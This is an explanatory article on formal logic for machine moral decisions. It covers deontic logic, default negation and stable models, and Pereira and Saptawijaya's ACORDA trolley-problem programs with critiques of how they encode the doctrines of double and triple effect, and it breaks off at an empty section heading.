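# Prospective logic, deontic logic and other formal logics for moral decisions in machines

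## What does a logic need in order to represent a moral decision?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into how a machine chooses its actions. Some researchers train systems on examples of moral judgment. Others, since the mid-2000s, have written moral principles as formal rules and had a computer derive which actions are permissible, obligatory or forbidden in a given situation. They draw on two older subjects, deontic logic and logic programming. Deontic logic, which philosophers have developed since the 1950s, has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In logic programming, a person writes a set of if-then rules (a logic program) and a computer derives facts from them.

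Formal logic is appealing because when a hospital robot's refusal of an instruction follows from written rules, someone can read the rules, check the steps and argue with either. But moral thinking is full of exceptions, broken duties and intentions, and the logic taught in introductory textbooks has no good way to represent them.

### Proofs and contradictions

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of them count as sentences. In propositional logic, the simplest case, letters such as p and q stand for whole statements, and a few connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if ... then") join them into longer ones. A rule of inference permits a step from sentences of a certain form to a new sentence. The best known is modus ponens, which goes from p and "if p then q" to q. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier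 sentences by a rule.

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what its letters mean, so a computer can check it without any information about hospitals. For the same reason, a valid proof establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true.

A contradiction is a sentence together with its own negation. Classical logic copes very badly with them. Suppose a robot's rules yield both p, "the robot must stay at the bedside", and not-p. Let q be any sentence whatever, say "the robot may break into the pharmacy". Then:

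1. From p, derive "p or q" (an "or" sentence is true as soon as one side of it is).
2. From "p or q" and not-p, derive q.

So the robot may break into the pharmacy. The same two lines also prove that it may not, since q can be any statement. Logicians call this explosion. If a machine acts on whatever it can prove, one contradiction anywhere in its rules is enough to permit any action. Designers can try to keep contradictions out, or they can weaken the logic so that line 2 is no longer a valid step. The drawback of weakening it is that people use that step all the time.

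### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Propositional logic can represent "the door is shut" and "the door ought to be shut" only as two unrelated letters. Deontic logic connects them with operators, where O(p) means "p is obligatory", P(p) means "p is permitted" and F(p) means "p is forbidden".

One operator is enough, because it defines the other two. The Finnish philosopher von Wright (1957), in *Deontic Logic*, started from permission. An act that is not permitted is forbidden, and an act is obligatory if its negation is forbidden; his example is that we must obey the law because we must not disobey it. The more common choice now is to start from obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) does:

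- P(p) means not-O(not-p): p is permitted when there is no duty to avoid it.
- F(p) means O(not-p): p is forbidden when there is a duty to avoid it.

An act is optional when neither it nor its negation is obligatory. Von Wright's example is smoking in a smoking compartment. Every act is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, and the permitted acts are those that are obligatory or optional.

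The operators behave much like "necessary" and "possible", as medieval logicians had already noticed. An important difference is that p is true if it is necessarily true, but O(p) does not imply that anyone does p, because people break their obligations. A moral logic therefore has to describe situations in which somebody has already done wrong and still give sensible answers about them.

Two acts can also be permitted separately but forbidden together, which a programmer could easily get wrong. In roughly von Wright's example, I may be free to promise you a gift or not, and free to give it or not, but still be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. A machine that checked its actions one at a time would miss this prohibition.

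Suppose Ann has promised one friend to attend a party and another to stay away. If p stands for her attending, she has the conflicting duties O(p) and O(not-p). These do not contradict each other on their own, since neither is the negation of the other. They do if we add what von Wright called the principle of permission, that at least one of any act and its negation is permitted. Equivalently, whatever is obligatory is permitted. O(p) then implies P(p), while O(not-p) is by definition the same as not-P(p). The result is a contradiction, from which every sentence follows by explosion.

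Von Wright based the principle on ordinary language, since people seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He thought this settled the matter, but it is not obvious that it does. Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas will say that Ann is in one, and that a logic is wrong for her if it makes her description of her situation contradictory. But giving up the principle also means giving up the neat division of acts into obligatory, optional and forbidden, because an act could then be both obligatory and forbidden.

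### Rules with exceptions

Most moral rules have exceptions, which classical logic handles awkwardly. For example, one must keep a promise unless keeping it would cause a death. In classical logic, this rule becomes two sentences, "if you made a promise, you must keep it" and "if keeping a promise would cause a death, you need not keep it". When someone has made a promise that would cause a death if kept, the two sentences lead to contradictory conclusions.

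One repair is to put the exception inside the rule: "if promised, and no life is at stake, then must keep". This is consistent, but a reasoner must now prove that no life is at stake before it can derive the duty. If the rule also includes the other exceptions a reasonable person would want, such as that the promise was extorted or that the other party has released you, the reasoner must disprove each of those too.

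Classical logic has difficulty representing moral decisions because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Everyday moral reasoning is nonmonotonic, since a new fact can lead us to withdraw an earlier conclusion. For example, we may conclude that Ann ought to meet Ben at noon, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that she has found an injured child on the road.

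Logic programs get this effect through default negation. The condition "not A" counts as true when the program cannot derive A. The promise rule becomes:

```
must_keep if promised, not life_at_stake.
promised.
```

A computer cannot derive life_at_stake here, so "not life_at_stake" holds and must_keep follows. If we add the line "life_at_stake.", must_keep no longer follows, with no contradiction and no change to the rule. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya say they use default negation because it suits moral rules that have exceptions.

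A drawback of "not A" is that it treats missing information as if A were false. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the example of a school bus at a railway crossing. If a rule lets the bus cross whenever the program cannot derive that a train is coming, the bus will cross even when the driver has not looked. A safer rule would require proof that the track is clear. The author of a moral program therefore has to decide, for each condition, whether ignorance should count as permission, and that is at least partly a moral choice.

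Default negation also raises a technical question, because rules can depend on each other's failure:

```
a if not b.
b if not a.
```

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) proposed a test for deciding whether *a*, *b* or both are true. The test starts with a candidate set of facts, M. It deletes every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in M, because M defeats that condition. It then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because M satisfies them. The resulting program contains no negation, so its consequences can be found by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If those consequences are exactly M, then M is a stable model, a set of facts that the program supports.

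The two-rule program has four candidates.

| Candidate M | Rules left after deletion | What they yield | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a. b. | a and b | no |
| a | a. | a | yes |
| b | b. | b | yes |
| a and b | none | nothing | no |

The program has exactly two stable models, one containing only a and the other only b. A program can also have no stable models, as with the single rule "p if not p". If p is assumed absent, the rule produces it, and if p is assumed present, the rule is removed and nothing supports p.

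Gelfond and Lifschitz wanted one correct answer to each query, so their method excluded programs with several stable models or none. Later programmers found it useful to have several models, since each can represent a possible situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya use a pair of rules like the rules for a and b to say that either a man or a rock is next to the person who has to decide, so one program covers both situations.

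Programmers rule out options by adding an integrity constraint, a rule that discards every model in which a stated condition holds. In a logic program of this kind, a forbidden option is just a discarded model, unless the programmer also adds vocabulary for duties. Deontic logic, by contrast, has "forbidden" in its language, so a proof can contain sentences about what is forbidden.

### The trolley cases

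The standard test for these programs is the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot's work of 1967. The driver of a trolley has fainted, and the trolley is heading for five people walking on the track, where the banks are too steep for them to get off in time. In each version, somebody nearby can save the five by an action that kills one man, or can do nothing and let them die. The question is whether the action is morally permissible.

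Pereira and Saptawijaya model six versions. They take the majority verdicts from John Mikhail, a legal scholar who put such cases to people of varied backgrounds.

| Case | The available action | What saves the five | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Hank can switch the trolley to a side track, where a man is standing | the trolley leaves their track | permissible |
| Footbridge | Ian can shove a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path | the man's body stops the trolley | impermissible |
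| Loop Track | Ned can switch the trolley to a side track that loops back to the main one; a heavy man is standing on the loop | the man's body slows the trolley | impermissible |
| Man-in-front | Oscar can switch the trolley to a side track with a heavy object on it; a man is standing in front of the object | the object slows the trolley | permissible |
| Drop Man | Victor can throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge onto the track | the man's body stops the trolley | impermissible |
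| Collapse Bridge | Walter can throw a switch that collapses a footbridge onto the track; a man is standing on it | the bridge stops the trolley | permissible |

Each of the six actions kills one person and saves five. A rule that only counts deaths therefore approves all six, and a rule that bans every act that kills rejects all six, so neither matches the verdicts. Physical contact doesn't explain the verdicts either, because most people condemn Victor's action even though he never touches the man he drops.

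The third column does separate them. In both Loop Track and Man-in-front, someone throws a switch, the trolley runs onto a side track and a man dies there. If the man had stayed at home, Ned's plan in Loop Track would fail, because it needs the trolley to hit him. Oscar's plan in Man-in-front would still work, because the heavy object would still be on the track, so the man's presence is only a misfortune to Oscar.

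The doctrine of double effect rests on this distinction. It can permit a harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good, but not as the intended means to it. Of the six cases in the table, the doctrine allows Bystander, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge and forbids the other three, matching the majority verdict in each. *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser et al., 2007) reports a web survey in which people's judgments also fit the doctrine, with little variation by gender, age or education. Most respondents could not state any such rule when asked to justify their judgments, so the doctrine summarises their answers well but may not be what produced them.

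Philosophers are less settled about Loop Track. According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, Michael Otsuka wrote in 2008 that turning the trolley there strikes most moral philosophers as permissible, the opposite of the survey result. To explain this intuition, he used Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm as a side effect from harm as an intended means. Kamm adds a case between the two, in which a person acts *because* a harm will occur but not *in order to* bring it about, and she holds that this can also be permissible.

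Her argument about the loop is roughly that Ned turns the trolley to remove the threat it poses as it heads straight for the five. Turning it creates a new problem, since the loop would bring the trolley back round to the same five people, but the man on the loop will stop it. Ned turns the trolley because it will hit the man, as turning it would otherwise be pointless, yet hitting the man need not be his aim. This defence isn't available to Ian on the footbridge, because he shoves the man so that the trolley will hit him, which both doctrines forbid.

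Double effect therefore forbids throwing the switch in Loop Track, while triple effect allows it. I think many readers will find Kamm's distinction weak, given that Ned would leave the switch alone if the loop were empty. Whatever its merits, the distinction requires a more detailed formal model. To apply double effect, a program needs to represent the available actions, their consequences and whether the harm helps bring about the good. To apply triple effect, it also has to represent something about why the agent acts, because triple effect allows throwing the switch even though the harm in Loop Track does help bring about the good.

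### How the field began

Formal thinking about duty is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces comparisons between obligation and necessity to tenth-century Islamic thought, and finds definitions of permission and prohibition in terms of obligation in Ockham and, more explicitly, in Leibniz. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first symbolic logic of duty in 1926, but it implied that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case, which leaves no room for wrongdoing.

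Deontic logic became an active field with von Wright's 1951 paper in *Mind*. His operators applied to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*, his system therefore couldn't express "it is obligatory that it be obligatory". His successors applied the operators to whole sentences instead, which led to standard deontic logic, where something is obligatory exactly when it holds in all ideal worlds.

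For half a century this was mainly a subject for philosophers and legal theorists. In the autumn of 2005, a symposium on machine ethics held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought together researchers who wanted to build moral reasoning into working systems. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Computational Modelling of Morality* lists the symposium's papers, which included alternatives to logic such as Marcello Guarini's neural networks and a statistical approach by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki. Both learned from examples of moral dilemmas.

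Two groups then took the opposite approach, in which people state the principle and the machine reasons from it. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006 to write moral codes in deontic logic and use a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to show that the right outcome follows from the code in force. Luís Moniz Pereira in Lisbon and Ari Saptawijaya of Universitas Indonesia were working on logic programs without deontic operators. Their programs generate the possible decisions in a dilemma and the consequences of each, discard the decisions that involve intentional killing, and rank the rest.

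## How does prospective logic reach a moral verdict?

An ordinary logic program derives what follows from the facts it has. An agent making a choice also needs to work out what would follow from things that are not yet true, such as its own possible actions. In 2006, the computer scientists Lopes and Pereira presented a method for doing this, called prospective logic programming, in *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA*, along with a working system called ACORDA (Portuguese for "wake up"). The program assumes each possible action in turn, derives its consequences and then chooses among the results. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their first trolley programs for ACORDA in 2007. Their longer 2009 version prints the programs for all six cases and adds the doctrine of triple effect.

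### From goals to possible futures

An abducible is a statement that a program may assume without deriving it. In the trolley programs, the abducibles are actions such as throwing a switch, but an abducible can also be a guess about the world, such as that a fire is causing smoke. In *Prospective Logic Agents*, Pereira and Lopes describe the cycle in which an agent uses abducibles, mostly with small examples from outside ethics.

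The agent first collects its current goals. It may not be able to achieve them all together, so the program treats each goal as something to try. A pair of rules that depend on each other's failure, like the rules for a and b in the previous section, then produces models for every set of goals the agent could achieve.

Next, the program reasons backwards from the goals to the abducibles that bear on them. Suppose Claire is thirsty and can drink tea or coffee. An abducible is available to the program only if there is an expectation for it and none against it:

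```
consider(A) if expect(A), not expect_not(A).
```

In Claire's program, coffee and tea are both expected options. Another rule yields expect_not(coffee) if her blood pressure is high, so adding that one fact removes coffee without changing the other rules. The program can also contain a priori preferences, which apply before it derives any consequences, such as Claire's preference for coffee over tea when she is sleepy. These filters matter because n abducibles have 2ⁿ combinations, so ten abducibles already have 1,024.

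For each combination that remains, the program adds the chosen abducibles to its rules as facts and derives the consequences. Pereira, Dell'Acqua and Lopes, in *On Preferring and Inspecting Abductive Models*, define the result exactly. If we leave out some extra constructions in their language, a set of statements M is an abductive stable model with assumptions Δ when:

1. M is a stable model of the program with the members of Δ added as facts.
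2. M does not contain *falsum*, a symbol that stands for falsity.
3. For every assumption in Δ, M contains an expectation for it and no expectation against it.

Each such model describes one possible future. Condition 2 enforces the integrity constraints. A constraint is a rule whose conclusion is *falsum*, so a model that satisfies the rule's conditions would have to contain *falsum* and is excluded.

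Constraints can also lead an agent to act when it has no goals. In one of Pereira and Lopes's examples, a weather forecast leads the agent to expect a tornado. One constraint rules out every model in which the tornado comes and the agent has not dealt with the emergency, which it can do only by boarding up the house. Another rules out boarding up the house when there are no boards at home, unless the agent goes out to buy some. If the forecast is for a tornado and there are no boards at home, the program therefore derives that the agent should go out and buy them.

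Several models usually satisfy the constraints. A posteriori preferences then rank or remove models by their consequences. The ranking can use numbers, as when Claire chooses between the car and the train for a trip to the beach. The car has a 0.7 probability of a traffic jam (utility −8) and a 0.3 probability of a comfortable ride (utility 10), so its expected utility is 0.7 × (−8) + 0.3 × 10 = −2.6. The train wastes her time (−4) but suits her concern for the environment (3), which gives a total of −1, so she takes the train. Pereira and Lopes did not want to leave responsible tasks to such sums alone. They thought an agent might also need precepts that it obeys whatever the numbers are, so they included a "moral theory" in their diagram of the cycle.

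If more than one model is left, the agent can consult an outside source, which Pereira and Lopes call an oracle. The oracle may be a sensor, another program or a person. For example, smoke in the London Underground may come from fire or tear gas. A fire would produce flames, so the agent checks for flames and drops the fire hypothesis if there are none. The oracle's answer may rule out some abducibles and make new ones available, so the agent repeats the cycle. It stops when only one model is left and adds that model's assumptions to its knowledge as facts.

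If several models remain and the agent has nothing left to ask, it splits into parallel simulations, each following one model. Pereira and Lopes deliberately leave open how to keep these simulations up to date and when to end them, and they say it is too early for a complete formal semantics of the whole procedure.

The trolley programs use only the middle of this cycle, from the abducibles to the preferences. All the relevant facts are in the program from the start, and there is no oracle to consult.

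### Hank and the switch

The Bystander program gives the man on the side track the name John and describes Hank's situation with three facts: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. Doing nothing is one of the abducibles:

```
expect(watching).
train_straight if consider(watching).
end(die(5)) if train_straight.
```

If Hank watches, the trolley goes straight on and kills five people. Under the general rule for "consider", consider(watching) should mean only that watching is available, but in these programs it is also where ACORDA either assumes the action or leaves it out. As a result, train_straight holds only in the models where Hank watches.

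The rules for the switch are a little longer:

```
expect(throwing_switch) if side_track.
turn_side if consider(throwing_switch).
kill(1) if human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) if turn_side, kill(N).
```

The capital letters are variables. If Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns. John fits the description of X in the third rule, so one person dies. The fourth rule then gives the ending: the five are saved and one person is the victim of a "ni_kill", the authors' label for a killing that is not intentional. Two more lines make the actions exclusive, because Hank can't both watch and throw the switch.

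So far, nothing rules out a model in which Hank does neither. Such a model would have no ending, and the program would have nothing to compare. The authors therefore add a constraint:

```
falsum if not observed_end.
```

The statement observed_end holds whenever the program derives either kind of ending. Every remaining model therefore contains a decision and its outcome.

A second constraint represents the part of the doctrine of double effect that forbids using a death as a means:

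```
falsum if intentional_killing.
intentional_killing if end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
```

The label "i_kill" stands for an intentional killing. It appears in neither of Hank's endings, so both models survive.

The last step is to look for the greater good. In the 2007 conference paper the preference is a piece of Prolog code that goes through the models one by one. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, replaced it with rules that are easier to read:

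```
elim([end(die(N))]) if exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]), N > K.
```

This rule eliminates any model in which N people die through inaction if another model saves the five but causes K unintended deaths, and N is greater than K. A second rule eliminates the rescue instead if N is less than or equal to K. Since five is more than one, the first rule eliminates watching and leaves throwing the switch.

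*Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* also lets the number of people on the side track vary. Hank still throws the switch when four people are there, but with five the mirror-image rule applies and he watches. A net gain of one life therefore counts as a greater good under the rule, and someone who thinks a rescue should save many more people than it kills would have to write a stricter comparison.

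The program also reaches a stronger verdict than the people surveyed, who judged whether Hank *may* throw the switch. The two models that pass the constraints are enough to settle that question, because he throws the switch in one and watches in the other, so he may do either. The preference then eliminates the model in which he watches, which turns a permission into a recommendation. Someone can consistently accept the doctrine of double effect and still think Hank is free to leave the switch alone. On that view, the program should have stopped before applying the preference.

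### Ian, John and the rock

In Footbridge, the only heavy object near Ian is a man, again called John. Pereira and Saptawijaya make the case more interesting by adding a rock to the bridge, so that Ian can shove either onto the track.

```
expect(shove(X)) if stand_near(X).
on_track(X) if consider(shove(X)).
stop_train(X) if on_track(X), heavy(X).
```

Two more rules count the deaths, one if the object on the track is human and none if it is inanimate. The endings then depend on what stopped the trolley:

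```
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) if human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) if inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Ian has three options.

| Ian's action | Ending | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | five die | passes the constraints, but the preference eliminates it because 5 > 0 |
| Shove John | five saved, one killed intentionally | the constraint against intentional killing discards it |
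| Shove the rock | five saved, nobody killed | survives |

Before the program compares any numbers, the constraint discards the model in which Ian shoves John, so the program never weighs John's life against the other five. Without the rock, the only option left is to watch, even if the trolley is heading for five thousand people. The program therefore treats the ban on intentional killing as absolute. Some moral philosophers would agree, but many people who condemn Ian for shoving John to save five would probably hesitate to condemn him if it saved five thousand.

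Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote another version in which Ian has either John or the rock beside him, but not both. Three models satisfy the constraints: watching beside John, watching beside the rock, and shoving the rock. The general preference rule would wrongly eliminate watching beside John because shoving the rock saves everyone, even though there is no rock to shove in that situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya replace it with a rule for this case alone, which eliminates any model in which the rock is next to Ian and people die. Under this rule, Ian watches if John is beside him and shoves the rock if the rock is beside him.

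The answer is sensible, but the need for a special rule points to a weakness in the method. Some differences between ACORDA's models come from the agent's choice and others from the state of the world, which the agent can't choose. It only makes sense to compare actions that are open to the agent in the same situation, but the general preference rule doesn't require this.

### The results, and the loop under each doctrine

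Pereira and Saptawijaya report the results of running nine programs. All use the doctrine of double effect except Loop Track (c), which uses triple effect.

| Program | Models that pass the constraints | Models left after the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | throw the switch; watch | throw the switch |
| Footbridge (a): a man and a rock | watch; shove the rock | shove the rock |
| Footbridge (b): a man or a rock | watch beside the man; watch beside the rock; shove the rock | watch beside the man; shove the rock |
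| Loop Track (a): a man on the left loop, a rock on the right | turn the trolley right; watch | turn the trolley right |
| Loop Track (b): a man or a rock on a single loop | watch with the man there; watch with the rock there; turn the trolley into the rock | watch with the man there; turn the trolley into the rock |
| Loop Track (c): a man on the loop, or an empty loop | watch or throw the switch, with the man there; watch or throw the switch, with the loop empty | throw the switch with the man there; watch with the loop empty |
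| Man-in-front | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |
| Drop Man | watch | watch |
| Collapse Bridge | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |

The authors say these results agree with most people's judgments. The double-effect programs do match the majority verdicts on the six cases, if we read "throw the switch" as "permissible" and leave out the rocks, which the authors added. Loop Track (c) doesn't match them, because triple effect allows Ned to turn the trolley towards a man on the loop.

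In Loop Track (c), a man may already be standing on the loop, or the loop may be empty. If it is empty, Ned can throw the switch and then shove a man onto the loop to stop the trolley. The program gives the two rescues different labels, "standing_hitting" if the man was already there and "placing_hitting" if Ned put him there. Under triple effect, only the second label counts as an intentional killing:

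```
intentional_killing if end(save_men, placing_hitting).
```

The constraint therefore rules out the model in which Ned shoves a man onto the loop, but keeps the one in which he turns the trolley towards a man already standing there.

Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference with a feature of ACORDA called inspection. When a program tries to establish a condition, it can normally assume further abducibles to make the condition true. When it inspects a condition, it only checks whether the condition holds given the assumptions made elsewhere. In Pereira and Lopes's example, an agent that has decided on tea may consider having a scone with it, but considering scones should not lead it to order tea. The rule for scones therefore inspects whether the agent is having tea. Pereira and colleagues implement the check with a statement, abduced(tea), which can be true only in a model that also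 assumes tea.

The same check distinguishes Ned's two rescues. In a model where Ned throws the switch, the program inspects whether there is a man on the loop. If a man was already standing there, the inspection succeeds without any further assumption, and Ned is acting *because* the trolley will hit the man. If the loop was empty, the inspection fails, and the program can put an obstacle on the loop only by assuming that Ned also shoves a man onto it. The shove serves to put the man in the trolley's path, so Ned would be acting *in order to* have the trolley hit him.

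This separates the two rescues neatly, but it detects whether Ned had to take an extra action to put the victim in place, while Kamm's distinction concerns Ned's aim. If Ned throws the switch because he wants the man on the loop dead, the program produces the same model as before. Drop Man poses another problem. Victor needs no extra action, since the switch he throws also drops the man in front of the trolley. A test that looked only for an extra action would class Victor with the Ned whom Kamm excuses.

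The triple-effect definition also works only for the program it was written for. In the Footbridge program, shoving John has the label "i_kill", which the definition does not include. Running Footbridge with that definition would therefore give the verdict that Ian may shove John, although both doctrines forbid it. The printed preference rules don't include "standing_hitting" either, so the final ranking in Loop Track (c) must depend on a rule that the paper omits.

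### How much did the programmers decide in advance?

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* that the program is "told" whether the outcome fits the ethical rule, because the labels "i_kill" and "ni_kill" are part of the description of the situation. They say the program therefore does not represent the reasoning that makes a killing intentional, and that each new case needs a new program.

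The objection is clearly right about Bystander. Its rule labels any death that results from turning the trolley "ni_kill", whatever the other facts of the case. But the other double-effect programs all use the pair of rules from Footbridge, which classify a killing as intentional if the object that stops or slows the trolley is human. In Man-in-front a man dies, but a rock slows the trolley, so the program derives an unintentional killing. The rules give opposite verdicts on Drop Man and Collapse Bridge because the falling object is the man himself in the first case and the bridge he is standing on in the second. So for five of the six cases the programmers supplied a general criterion, and ACORDA applied it to the facts.

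The doctrine of double effect, however, forbids using harm as a means, and whether the trolley hits something human is only a rough guide to whether harm was used that way. Suppose the man on Hank's side track is so heavy that his body stops the trolley. The five are already safe once the trolley leaves their track, so his death does nothing to save them and the doctrine allows Hank to throw the switch. But the Footbridge rule counts the killing as intentional because a human stopped the trolley. The Bystander program avoids this mistake only because it uses a different rule.

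The criterion can also fail in the other direction, by missing an intentional killing. Suppose that Ian can save the five by killing a guard, taking his key and unlocking an emergency brake. The brake stops the trolley, and because the brake is inanimate, the rule labels the guard's death unintentional. Since five is more than one, the program then recommends killing him.

A person who understood the doctrine would get both cases right by asking whether the harm helped cause the rescue. The trolley programs contain the causal steps, as if-then rules, but no rule for working out the answer from them. Berreby and colleagues try to supply one by describing the world without ethical labels and applying separate ethical rules to a model of its causes. Pereira and Saptawijaya themselves later turned to counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened without the harm.

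Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raise a different objection to logic programs for double effect. They direct it at Berreby and colleagues and at Pereira and Saptawijaya's later work, but it also applies to the ACORDA programs. These programs use extensional languages, which means roughly that replacing one name for a thing with another doesn't change what is true. This doesn't hold for intentions. Ian may intend to shove the man beside him without intending to shove his long-lost brother, even if the man is his brother. A program that treats "intends" as an ordinary relation between Ian and a person will conclude that he both does and doesn't intend to shove the same man. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want special operators for belief, knowledge and intention.

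This gap matters little in the six trolley cases, because everyone knows what is on the track and the agent's purpose is always to save the five. It would matter much more for a machine that had to act on mistaken information or judge what somebody else had done.

The agreement with majority opinion is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Pereira and Saptawijaya define an appropriate moral decision as one that conforms to what most people decide, and they knew the verdicts when they wrote the rules. Reproducing those verdicts shows that ACORDA can express this version of the doctrine and that the rules work together. Readers can also trace every discarded action to a particular line of the program and dispute it. The result doesn't show that the program can recognise an intentional killing in a case Pereira and Saptawijaya had not thought about. The versions with rocks come closest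 to testing this, because they reuse the rules for the endings with somewhat different facts. A proper test would give the same program new dilemmas, described by someone who did not know how the rules assign their labels.

### Plans for conflicts, speed and mistakes

The trolley programs settle conflicts between moral considerations by always applying constraints before preferences, but they have no way to settle a conflict between two constraints. If a programmer adds a constraint against letting five people die and runs Footbridge without the rock, shoving John breaks one constraint and doing nothing breaks the other. No model satisfies both, so the program recommends no action to Ian. This is better than classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement, but Ian still has to decide what to do.

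Pereira and Saptawijaya planned to use metarules to settle such conflicts between moral rules. They also wanted a general set of protocols for how moral rules interact, which they call metamorality. In Ian's case, a metarule might rank the ban on intentional killing above the duty to rescue. Someone would still have to decide on that ranking, which is the hardest moral question, but stating it in a separate rule at least makes it easy to find.

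Another plan was to precompile moral rules. Generating and comparing every model takes time, and some decisions have to be quick. A system could deliberate in advance and store the result as a simple rule for use in an emergency, but the rule has to include enough of the conditions. "Turn the trolley if more people are on the main track" works in Bystander, but under double effect it gives the wrong answer in Loop Track. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015), in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, report later work on a related idea from psychology, the dual-process model, in which moral judgment comes partly from quick intuition and partly from slower deliberation.

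Pereira and Saptawijaya also wanted ACORDA to learn from its mistakes. After each action, the system would receive a report of what had happened. An unexpected result might mean that its knowledge of the action was incomplete or partly false. The system would then add constraints, revise its utilities or recalculate its probabilities. This could correct a program that was wrong about whether a rock would stop a trolley, but not one that had mislabelled the guard's death as unintentional, because the rescue would still go as predicted.

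## How can a program tell an intended harm from a side effect?

The ACORDA programs classify a killing as intentional when a human body stops the trolley. This rule misclassifies the case in which Ian kills a guard to get his key. Later programs are designed to infer from a description of the events whether the harm helped bring about the good, so that nobody has to write the answer into each case.

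### Removing the harm

In *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) use a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, to tell an intended harm from a side effect. When an action causes a harm and achieves a goal, they test the statement "if the harm had not happened, the goal would not have been achieved". If the statement is true, the harm was a means to the goal and the action is impermissible. If it is false, the harm was a side effect.

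The method follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation but leaves out his probabilities. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, set out three steps:

1. *Abduction.* The program starts from what happened, including the harm and the achieved goal, and finds assumptions that explain it. It adds these assumptions as facts.
2. *Action.* The program switches the harm off. Every rule that could produce the harm gets the extra condition "not make_not(harm)", and the new fact make_not(harm) then blocks those rules. The other rules stay as they were.
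3. *Prediction.* The program recomputes the consequences and checks whether the goal still follows.

Their first example compares two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber attacks civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war:

```
end_war if terrorize_enemy.
terrorize_enemy if kill_civilian.
kill_civilian if bomb_civilian.
bomb_civilian if terror_bombing.
```

The tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die:

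```
end_war if bomb_military.
bomb_military if tactical_bombing.
kill_civilian if tactical_bombing.
```

If we block kill_civilian in the first program, nothing terrorises the enemy and the war goes on, but if we block it in the second program, the war still ends. The test therefore forbids terror bombing and allows tactical bombing, as the doctrine does.

Another of their programs covers both Bystander and Loop Track. An agent can divert the trolley to a side track where a heavy man is standing, but in the fog he sees only part of that track and takes it to be straight. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

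```
hit if divert, man_on_side_track.
saved if straight_track, divert.
saved if loop_track, hit, man_is_heavy.
straight_track if foggy.
loop_track if not foggy.
```

While it is foggy, this is the Bystander case. If "hit" is blocked, "saved" still holds through the second rule, so the man's death is a side effect and the agent may divert the trolley. When the fog lifts, an update removes "foggy" and the track becomes a loop. Blocking "hit" now also blocks "saved", so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. The two cases differ here by only one fact, whereas in ACORDA they were separate programs.

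Footbridge needs three rules in this style:

```
saved if hit.
hit if man_on_track.
man_on_track if shove.
```

The five are not saved without the collision, so Ian may not shove the man. The test also handles the two cases on which the ACORDA rule failed. If the man on Hank's straight track happens to be heavy enough to stop the trolley, the five are still safe if he is not hit, so his death is a side effect. If Ian kills a guard for the key to an emergency brake, he would not have the key without the guard's death, so the death counts as a means.

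The counterfactual test covers only one part of double effect, because it doesn't compare the sizes of the harm and the good. An action that saved one person and killed a hundred as a side effect would pass. A program still needs something like ACORDA's preferences to rule it out.

The result also depends on which event the programmer names as the harm. In the Footbridge rules above it is "hit", but the main harm to the man is his death. Suppose we add the rule "dead if hit" and remove his death instead of the hit. The trolley still hits him and the five are still saved, so the program classifies his death as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A terror bomber can argue the same way by claiming that he only needed the civilians to look dead until the war was over.

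The program can't settle such disputes, because the programmer chooses the steps between action and outcome. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, make roughly this criticism of Pereira and Saptawijaya's work: the programmer states how an action leads to its consequences, instead of the program inferring it. In the guard's case, one programmer might write "has_key if guard_dead", which forbids the attack, while another might write "has_key if attack_guard", which allows it.

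Pereira and Saptawijaya add another counterfactual for triple effect, "if the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit". In Loop Track nobody pushed him, so the statement fails and Ned may divert the trolley. If the loop is empty and Ned has to push a man onto it, the statement holds and triple effect forbids the plan. Like ACORDA's inspection, this test detects an extra action but not what Ned intends.

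Pereira and Saptawijaya now report that 56% of respondents in Hauser and colleagues' survey thought diverting the trolley in Loop Track was permissible. In their ACORDA work, they had taken the majority view to be that it was impermissible. Ordinary opinion about this case seems close to evenly split, so it offers little support to either doctrine.

### Harms with a backup

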